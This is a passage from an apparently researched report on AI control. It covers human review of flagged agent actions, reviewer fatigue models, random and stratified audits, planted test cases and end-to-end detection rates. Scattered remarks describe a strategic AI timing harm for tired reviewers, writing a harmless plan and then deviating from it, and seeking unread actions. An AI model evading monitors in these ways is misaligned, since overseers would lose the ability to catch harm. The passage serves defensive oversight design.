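Imperfect recognition also raises the minimum review rates that protect against deliberate harm. To keep the average loss from one deliberate act below *V*, when a miss costs *L* and the reviewer recognises a share *q* of harmful cases, the company has to review that type of action with probability at least

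(1 − *V*/*L*) / *q*.

If a harmful permission change could cost $100,000 and the company accepts a loss of $30,000, a perfect reviewer would need to check 70% of permission changes. A reviewer who recognises only 70% of harmful changes would need to check every one. If the company accepts only $10,000, that reviewer would need to check 129% of changes, which is impossible. Two such reviewers, if their misses are independent, would together catch 91% of the harmful changes they both read. That just meets the target if both read nearly every change, but it takes about 40 of the day's 100 checks.

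### When more review catches less

These calculations all assume that reviewers recognize harmful actions at the same rate all day. If the rate falls as reviewers get tired, sending them too many harmless actions can cause them to miss some harmful ones.

Turan simulated this with the 125 labelled coding actions described earlier. The simulated reviewer catches everything until she reaches her capacity, *C*. After that, her reliability on case number *n* is

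1 − 0.02 × (*n* − *C*), but never less than 0.2.

A reviewer with a capacity of 50 cases is certain to recognise a dangerous action in her 50th case, but has an 80% chance in her 60th and a 20% chance from her 90th onwards. Turan then varied how many actions the system escalated. Escalating too few let dangerous actions run without review, while escalating too many sent them to a reviewer who was past her capacity.

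| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 cases | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 cases | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the last row, the safest policy escalates 72% of the 125 actions, so it stops at 90 reviews, just as the reviewer reaches her lowest reliability. Escalating every action adds 35 cases, most of them less suspicious, and pushes some dangerous ones to a point where she will probably miss them. The 72% figure doesn't carry over to other workloads. At the invented company, it would mean 7,200 reviews a day.

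Turan assumed this fatigue curve and did not measure it. The perfect start, the two points lost per case and the floor of 20% are all choices, and some loss from over-escalation follows almost directly from them. Turan acknowledges this and says a study of real reviewers should come next. The decline among the testers supports the direction of the curve but not its shape. They began at about 17%, already below the simulated reviewer's minimum of 20%.

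The result also depends on the order in which the reviewer reads cases. In the formula, her reliability on a case depends only on how many came before it. If the company ranks the day's cases and she starts with the most suspicious, extra cases at the bottom can't reduce what she has already caught, and a 20% chance of catching something is better than none. On this model, a company that reviews at the end of the day has no reason to stop early, unless seeing a long queue makes people rush from the start. The danger is greater for actions on hold, which reviewers have to take more or less as they arrive. An hour of harmless requests can leave a reviewer with too little attention for the next one. Turan's simulation also suggests that escalating fewer routine actions gives some protection against deliberate attempts to overload the reviewer.

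### A deferral rule that accounts for fatigue

A system can decide case by case whether a review is worth the reviewer's attention, instead of setting one escalation rate. Suppose a reviewer is right 95% of the time on her first 50 cases of the day and 70% of the time after that. Early in the day, a case arrives that the AI has a 90% chance of getting right. The basic deferral rule sends it to her, for a gain of five points. But if at least 50 harder cases are coming, on which the AI is right only 60% of the time, the early case pushes one of them out of her first 50. Her accuracy on that harder case drops from 95% to 70%, so reviewing the early case gains five points on that case and loses 25 on the later one.

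Zhang and colleagues built a system called FALCON to make this tradeoff. At each step, its inputs are the new case and the number of cases the person has already handled. Unlike the time-aware method described earlier, FALCON counts only the cases sent to the person, so each deferral affects how well that person will do later.

In its model of fatigue, the person first improves a little as she warms up. Her accuracy after *n* cases then follows

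*b* + (*m* − *b*) / (1 + exp(*k* × (*n* − *n*₀))),

where *m* is her peak accuracy, *b* is her lowest, *n*₀ is the midpoint of the decline and *k* sets how steep it is. With a peak of 100%, a low of 70%, a midpoint of 75 cases and *k* at 0.1, she is right about 98% of the time after 50 cases, 85% after 75 and 72% after 100. Unlike Turan's straight line, this curve falls slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off.

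The researchers trained FALCON by trial and error on sequences of 100 or 200 images, rewarding it for each correct final answer. A penalty grew whenever the share of cases sent to the person left a chosen range, so the system couldn't improve its score just by asking for more help. They compared methods by average accuracy across all possible splits between person and AI. On CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories, FALCON averaged 74.0%, compared with 71.0% for the best alternative. On three other image sets, the gain was 0.9 to 1.5 points.

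FALCON had a larger advantage when the simulated person tired quickly. In one CIFAR-100 test, the person's accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases. Without retraining for that pattern, FALCON beat the best alternative by 4.2 points, compared with 2.5 points when the person's accuracy stayed above 80% throughout. It also outperformed the other methods when the simulated person followed the radiologists' curve.

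The reviewers were simulated, though. They made errors at random, found every case equally tiring, and recovered only between sessions. Training the rule also requires the right answer for every case, which a company doesn't have for harmful actions. In AI control, such a rule could help allocate the reviews left over after the required minimums. It shouldn't reduce those minimums late in the day, because a strategic system could wait until then to act harmfully. The company should send late cases to a rested reviewer instead.

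### Giving reviewers a better chance

Sending tired reviewers fewer cases, the simplest remedy, doesn't always work. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who don't work in software to supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the user's request, for example by adding travel insurance or reading private messages. One group decided on every action. For a second group, a model approved 8 actions and left the other 10 to the person. A third group first set a rule for each of four kinds of action: always allow, always ask or never allow.

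| | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides on everything | 18 | 59.6% |
| Model approves routine actions | 10 | 53.9% |
| Person sets rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Neither way of reducing the prompts raised the share of overreaching actions that people blocked. The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions it was asked about. Yan estimates, after adjustment, that this group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on everything. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the study is weak evidence about reviewers who face hundreds. But it does suggest that fewer prompts won't help much if reviewers still have no good reason to reject an action.

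Reviewing fewer cases is more clearly useful if the company uses the time it saves, for example by having two people read each of the 50 most suspicious actions instead of one person reading each of 100. If each reviewer recognises 70% of the harmful actions they read and their misses are independent, together they catch 91%. When five harmful actions are in the top 50, they find about 4.6 a day, slightly more than the 4.2 from single reading. When only three are, they find about 2.7. Double reading therefore suits a monitor that ranks most of the harmful actions near the top of its list.

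Reviewers also need to see enough to recognise the harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and the request doesn't show that the agent built the file from raw invoices. To test how much context helps, the researchers had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful, using one of four displays.

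| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's limits and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Spelling out the consequence, such as "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows", may have helped further. The adjusted estimate is a 7.9-point reduction in wrong approvals, but the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Spelling out the consequence didn't help when the harm depended on several earlier steps. In those cases, there were 7 wrong approvals out of 30 with or without it.

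The extra time is trivial for a reviewer who has six minutes, but the extra refusals matter more. If the invented company's reviewers refused 14.2% of the 94 harmless actions in their queue, they would block about 13 a day, compared with 8 using the short description. All these detection rates would probably be lower at the company, because only 6% of the requests in its queue are harmful, compared with half in the test.

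When a display tells reviewers the consequence of a request, they also depend on the monitor that works it out. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor raised alerts on 107 of 120 harmful requests. For requests whose harm could be recognized only from earlier steps, its detection rate fell from 86% to 64% when its records were incomplete. The company should therefore let reviewers open the full log behind each stated consequence and show them any gaps in it.

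Rotation deals with fatigue more directly. Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, shorter shifts and moving people between tasks, with planted test cases to show when someone needs a rest. Their position paper reports no trial of these measures, but Turan's formula gives a rough idea of their possible effect. Suppose the company's reviewers have a capacity of only 10 cases, and the 6 harmful flags are spread evenly through the queue. Two people who read 50 cases each would catch 67% of them, or 4.0 a day. Four people who read 25 each would catch 90%, or 5.4 a day, in the same total hours. If their capacity were 50, splitting the work this way would catch no more flags, so the company should find out how quickly its reviewers tire before it reorganises their shifts.

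Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation. The invented company could, for example, hide the suspicion score until the reviewer has decided. The researchers also recommend regular practice at the underlying work without AI, since people who only supervise may gradually lose the skill they need to notice mistakes.

The company could also have people approve or reject plans instead of single actions. Its agents work in about 250 sessions a day. If reading a plan takes six minutes, 100 checks would cover 40% of the plans, compared with 1% of the actions. Reviewers would also judge whether the work should happen at all, which is easier than judging whether a particular command is safe. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people do consider this question, although no study described here has tested whether they catch more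 harm by reviewing plans.

An agent's actions still need checking after a person approves its plan. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed tended to treat the plan as an accurate account of the work, but an agent can depart from it by mistake, and a strategic system could deliberately write a harmless plan and then do something else. The company's trusted monitor would have to compare each action with the approved plan and send any serious departure back to a person. For this comparison, it would have to use its own record of events rather than the agent's description.

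## Measuring what the review misses

The invented company's monitor detects 60% of harmful actions, but a real company couldn't calculate that rate from its reviews because it wouldn't know how many of the 9,900 unreviewed actions were harmful.

### Why flagged cases can't reveal the misses

Doctors have the same difficulty with screening tests, because most patients who have a biopsy are those whose scan looked abnormal. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer.

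Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if 5 in 40 patients with normal scans have cancer, then about 50 of all 400 such patients do. By the same reasoning, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans have cancer. The scan's real detection rate is therefore about 67/117, or 57%. Statisticians call this error *verification bias*.

A monitor can be accurate overall and still miss most of the harm. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a simple keyword filter and ran it on 1.7 million online comments, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but removed only 33% of the toxic ones. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues argue that these reports should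 include the detection rate, which a platform can estimate only if people also read a sample of the comments its filter left up.

Reviewers also have to read that sample as carefully as flagged cases. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that if doctors use a better test to confirm positive results than negative ones, they will overestimate both how much disease the original test catches and how many healthy patients it clears. The company would make the same mistake if reviewers spent six minutes on each flagged action and one minute on each unflagged one. It can avoid this by mixing both kinds into one queue and hiding the scores from reviewers.

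### What ten random audits a day can show

Suppose the company spends 10 of its 100 daily checks on a random audit of the unflagged actions, and that reviewers recognise any harm they see. Four of the 9,900 actions are harmful, so the expected catch is

10 × 4/9,900 = 0.004 a day,

or about one in 250 working days. This is a hopeless way to catch harm. The company does it to learn how much its monitor misses, although random checks also make it harder for a strategic system to find actions that are sure to go unread.

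In about 36% of years, none of the 2,500 audits will find a harmful action. If a share *p* of unflagged actions is harmful, the chance of such a clean year is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/2,500, or 0.12%. More generally, the *rule of three* gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the harmful share after *n* clean audits. After a clean year, the company can therefore be 95% confident that its monitor missed fewer than about 12 harmful actions a day. The monitor also flagged six harmful actions a day, so its detection rate was at least 6/(6 + 12), or 33%.

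Finding one harmful action would give a best estimate of four misses a day, which happens to be correct, but the 95% interval would still run from 0.1 to 22. Cronin and Vickers show how much a single case can change the result. If doctors had found two cancers among the 40 normal scans instead of five, the corrected detection rate would have been 77%. With one it would have been 87%, and with none 100%. They also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a rate of 100% because it found no missed cases. One missed case would have reduced the rate to 70%. A company that finds no harmful actions should therefore report the upper bound on misses rather than a perfect detection rate.

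To estimate the number of misses to within 20%, the company would need about 240,000 audits, which would take 95 years at ten per working day. But it can detect a large failure much sooner. If the monitor stopped recognising some common kind of harm and missed 100 harmful actions a day, ten daily audits would find one of these actions after about ten working days on average.

Reviewers' errors also affect these results. If reviewers recognise 70% of the harm they see, a year in which they find none only shows that there were fewer than about 17 misses a day. If they recognise 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, the bound is 87 a day.

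False alarms distort the estimate in the other direction. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used an AI model to find pregnancies in police crash reports, warns that when only about one case in a thousand is real, even a small false alarm rate makes a corrected count meaningless. If the company's reviewers wrongly called 1% of harmless actions harmful, 2,500 audits would produce 25 false finds and one real one. The company should investigate each find thoroughly before counting it.

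### Auditing some scores more often

The company can find more misses with the same ten audits if it uses the monitor's scores. Suppose that three of the four missed actions are among 1,000 with middling scores, just below the threshold, and the other is among the 8,900 with low scores. If all ten audits go to the middling scores, reviewers will find

10 × 3/1,000 = 0.03 a day,

or 7.5 a year, about seven times as many as before. But they will learn nothing about the low scores.

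If the company audits both groups at different rates, it has to correct for the difference. Let *π* be the chance that a given action had of being selected. The estimated number of harmful actions is then

the sum of 1/*π* over the harmful actions that reviewers found.

An action with a 1 in 250 chance of selection counts as 250 actions if reviewers find it and as zero otherwise. On average it counts as 250 × 1/250 = 1, which is why the estimate is unbiased. Actions with no chance of selection always count as zero, however many there are, so every action needs some chance. A flagged action that reviewers are certain to read has *π* = 1 and counts once.

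For example, suppose the company audits four actions with middling scores and six with low scores a day. Each harmful action found counts as 1,000/4 = 250 if its score is middling and 8,900/6 = 1,483 if its score is low. In a typical year, reviewers find three harmful actions with middling scores and none with low scores, so the estimate is 750 misses over 250 days, or three a day. About once every six years, they also find one with a low score, which adds almost six a day to that year's estimate.

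The best division depends on whether the company wants to find misses or count them.

| Daily audits, middling and low scores | Misses found a year | Standard error of the estimated misses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 and 6 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 8 and 2 | 6.1 | 4.4 |
| 10 and 0 | 7.5 | No estimate for low scores |

The first row is close to a purely random audit. The second has the smallest standard error, and follows a formula known as Neyman allocation. As *AB/BA analysis* (2022), a paper on testing voice-activated devices, sets it out, the number of audits in a group should be proportional to

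*N* × √(*p* × (1 − *p*)),

where *N* is the size of the group and *p* is the share of it that is harmful. This gives about 55 for the middling scores and 94 for the low ones, a ratio of roughly four to six.

The third row finds twice as many misses as the second but estimates their number less accurately than a random audit, because one rare find among the low scores would add 18 a day to the estimate. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) reports the same problem in survey data. Choosing whom to survey using a model's poor estimates of its own uncertainty gave less accurate results than a random sample. The paper's remedy is to mix the two ways of sampling, and it proves that the best mixture does at least as well as either one if there is enough data to find it.

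The invented company doesn't have that much data, since it doesn't know where its misses are and finds only a few a year. It could use half its audits for a random sample of all unflagged actions and half for actions with middling scores. It would then find 4.3 misses a year with a standard error of 3.2, which is better than a random audit on both measures. If the monitor's scores turned out to be useless, it would still have five random audits a day.

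Platforms have an easier task because the content they look for is more common. Wei and colleagues found that 4.1% of the comments their filter had left up were toxic, about 100 times the share of the invented company's unflagged actions that are harmful. They used a second model's scores to group these comments, then read a few from each group to decide where to read more. The best versions of this method needed up to half as many labels as random sampling. With a poor second model, the method would have saved fewer labels, but the estimate would not have been biased because people made the final judgments.

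The company may care more about the cost of what it missed than the number. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), which estimates dollar totals from administrative records, makes the chance of human review proportional to

*m* × √(*f* × (1 − *f*)),

where *m* is the money at stake and *f* is the estimated probability. A $10,000 payment with a 1% chance of being harmful scores 995, and a $100 file edit with a 10% chance scores 30. The company should audit such payments about 33 times as often. The formula gives too little weight to cases where the monitor is confident and wrong, which is another reason to keep some audits purely random.

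### Planted test cases

Random audits find too few harmful actions to show how often reviewers recognise them. To measure that, the company can add *planted test cases*, whose right answers it already knows, to the queue. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted harmful actions, the 95% interval for their recognition rate is about 60% to 78%. If two reviewers each see 50 cases and catch 35, the interval for each reviewer is wider, at 56% to 81%. The company has to make sure that a test case doesn't run if a reviewer approves it.

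Airports have used this method for years. In *threat image projection*, software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into scans of passengers' bags. *Covert Testing*, a page by the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), describes a library of tens of thousands of these images, which the agency regularly updates with new threats. An image can appear at any time, and the agency adjusts officers' training based on what they miss. At many airports under EU rules, a screener whose catch rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

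In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied a European airport where screeners caught 88% of planted threat images. The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images, and estimated that 34% looked unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, and others were where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Unrealistic images should be easier to spot, so the researchers think the 88% probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch. But people who do well on planted images also do better on certification tests, so the rate is still useful for comparing screeners.

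Only 8% of the images inside bags looked unrealistic, compared with 65% of those on loose items in a tray. The company may likewise find it easier to hide a planted command in a long, busy session than in a short one. It should still plant some in short sessions, or reviewers may stop looking there. It can also ask reviewers afterwards which cases they thought were planted. If they guess much better than chance, the company should discount their catch rate.

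The planted cases also have to cover the right kinds of harm. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2019 report by the US Congress's audit office, found that TSA had improved its covert tests but needed to base more of them on risk. For the company, that would mean planting harmful permission changes more often than trivial file edits. Even then, it can plant only harms it can imagine, and a strategic system might do something else. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes software that helps people look for unfamiliar harm by showing them candidate behaviours without using preset categories of misbehaviour. This method can't produce a detection rate, so its developers measure how many actions a person has to read before finding a real problem.

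Planting cases can also change how reviewers behave. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* reports an experiment with 290 people who looked for cancerous cells on a medical labelling platform. A third of the images had known answers, and participants learned after each of these whether they had been right. Among the other images, 20% showed cancerous cells. When the share among the known images rose from 20% to 50%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the others but raised more false alarms. The paper therefore treats the mix of known cases as a setting an organisation can adjust.

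If the company adds five harmful test cases a day to a queue in which about six of 100 actions are harmful, the harmful share nearly doubles, which may make reviewers more alert. The added alertness helps as long as the company keeps planting cases, but the measured rate may not hold if it stops. The company could give reviewers feedback on some test cases to train them, and withhold it on others that it uses for measurement.

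Testing is of little use if nobody collects the results. GAO reported in 2016 that some US airports had not submitted required data on screeners' test performance between 2009 and 2014. TSA did not systematically analyse the results for national trends, and it had found the pass rates from one of its covert testing programmes unreliable.

### One rate for the whole scheme

The company ultimately wants to know what share of all harmful actions its review stops, which is the *end-to-end detection rate*. If its monitor sends 60% of harmful actions to reviewers and they recognise 70% of those, the rate is

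0.60 × 0.70 = 42%,

or 4.2 of the day's ten. Any other stage adds another factor. If reviewers reach only 90% of harmful actions in time to prevent the damage, the rate falls to 38%.

Multiplying the rates assumes that reviewers recognise the same share of harmful actions whether or not the monitor flags them. That is doubtful, because some harmful actions are hard for both the monitor and the reviewers to detect. Suppose half of the harmful actions are obvious and half are disguised.

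| Kind of harm | Monitor flags | Reviewers recognise | Flagged and recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Disguised | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Average | 60% | 70% | 48% |

The true rate is 48%, not 42%, because the monitor mostly flags the obvious cases that reviewers are good at. But reviewers recognise only 55% of the harm that the monitor misses. The company should therefore use 55%, not 70%, to interpret its random audits. This raises the upper bound after a clean year from 17 misses a day to 22. Similarly, the testers in Anthropic's study stopped a smaller share of the dangerous commands that the classifier allowed than of those it blocked.

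Multiplying can also overstate the rate. A monitor might be best at spotting harm spread over many steps, which reviewers find hardest to spot. If the reviewers' two rates in the table were swapped, the end-to-end rate would be only 36%.

To avoid relying on this assumption, the company can plant harmful actions before the monitor scores them and follow each one through the whole process. If the monitor flags 60 of 100 planted actions and reviewers stop 42 of those, the process stops 42% overall, with a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 52%. The test uses only 60 reviews, because nobody reads the 40 actions that the monitor misses. The result still depends on how closely the planted actions resemble real ones, so the company should also report it separately for each kind of harm.

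Engineers can also test the monitor on its own. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) uses constructed cases of safety and permission violations, biased or flattering answers, and work that satisfies the wording of a task but not its purpose, and reports a miss rate and a false alarm rate. A good score doesn't show how well the monitor works on the company's actions, or whether it puts the harmful ones in the top 100.

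Reviewers may also make the same errors as each other. In a laboratory experiment that *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* reanalyses, students looked for cancerous cells, which appeared in 10% of the images, and missed 51.1% of them on average. A majority vote of seven students did even worse, because most of them tended to make the same error. The company can check how far this applies to its two reviewers by showing both the same planted cases. If each misses 30% of the cases, and 20% are missed by both, a second reading raises the catch rate from 70% to 80%, compared with 91% if their errors were independent.

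### Dividing the hundred checks

The company could start with the following split.

| Use | Checks a day | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked review | 85 | About 3.6 to 4.0 harmful actions caught a day |
| Random audits | 10 | A yearly upper bound on misses, and a warning of large failures |
| Planted cases | 5 | Reviewers' recognition rate to within about nine points every four weeks |

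With all 100 checks on ranked review, reviewers who recognise 70% of harm would catch 4.2 harmful actions a day. Using 15 of those checks for measurement therefore means between 0.2 and 0.6 fewer catches a day, depending on how strongly harm clusters at the top of the list. The planted cases should go through the monitor before they reach reviewers. If the monitor flags 60% of them, the company needs to plant about eight a day for five to reach reviewers.

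Tax authorities face the same choice between catching offenders and measuring how much they miss. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) simulated nine years of audits with real US tax returns, choosing 600 from more than 10,000 each year. They compared how much unpaid tax each selection method found and how accurately it estimated the average underpayment.

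| Method | Unpaid tax found | Average error of the estimate | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| The same, with 10% chosen at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Weighted random draw | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Random only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

Choosing 10% at random reduced the average error by more than half. It also reduced the tax found by about 5%, but that drop could be due to chance. The weighted draw, which used the inverse-probability formula, had almost no average error, but any single run could be far off. Henderson and colleagues could reduce that spread by guaranteeing each group a minimum chance of selection, but this lowered the tax found somewhat.

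The simulation supports keeping a modest share of audits random, but the invented company would learn less from its own random audits. Nearly half of the randomly chosen tax returns led to a correction of at least $200, while the company's random audits find about one harmful action a year. The company keeps them mainly to notice if the monitor fails badly.

The split applies to the checks left after mandatory reviews and the minimum review rates for dangerous actions. If the company meets a minimum by picking cases at random, those reviews also measure how common harm is in that type of action, so it doesn't need to audit that type separately.

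Several results would justify changing the split. If the company divides its ten audits between random and middling cases, and the monitor still misses four harmful actions a day, the audits should find three of them in one month by chance at most once in 200 months. If they do find three, the company should audit more actions like those and correct the monitor. If reviewers find nothing in the last 20 places of the ranked list for a month, harmful actions probably cluster near the top, and some of those checks would be more useful as audits or second readings.

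If reviewers go from catching 70 in 100 planted cases to catching 65, the drop could easily be chance, but a drop to 55 probably isn't. After a drop that large, if the cases haven't become harder, the company should give each reviewer less to review, since tired reviewers miss more. If reviewers catch nearly every planted case, the company should make the cases harder before it concludes that it can plant fewer.

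The company should also change the split whenever it replaces the agents' model, the monitor or an important tool, because its old audits come from a system it no longer runs. The count for the rule of three then restarts from zero. Even 300 clean audits could not rule out as many as 99 misses a day, and completing those audits at ten a day would take six weeks. To complete them in one week, the company would have to use 60 of its 100 daily checks for random audits.
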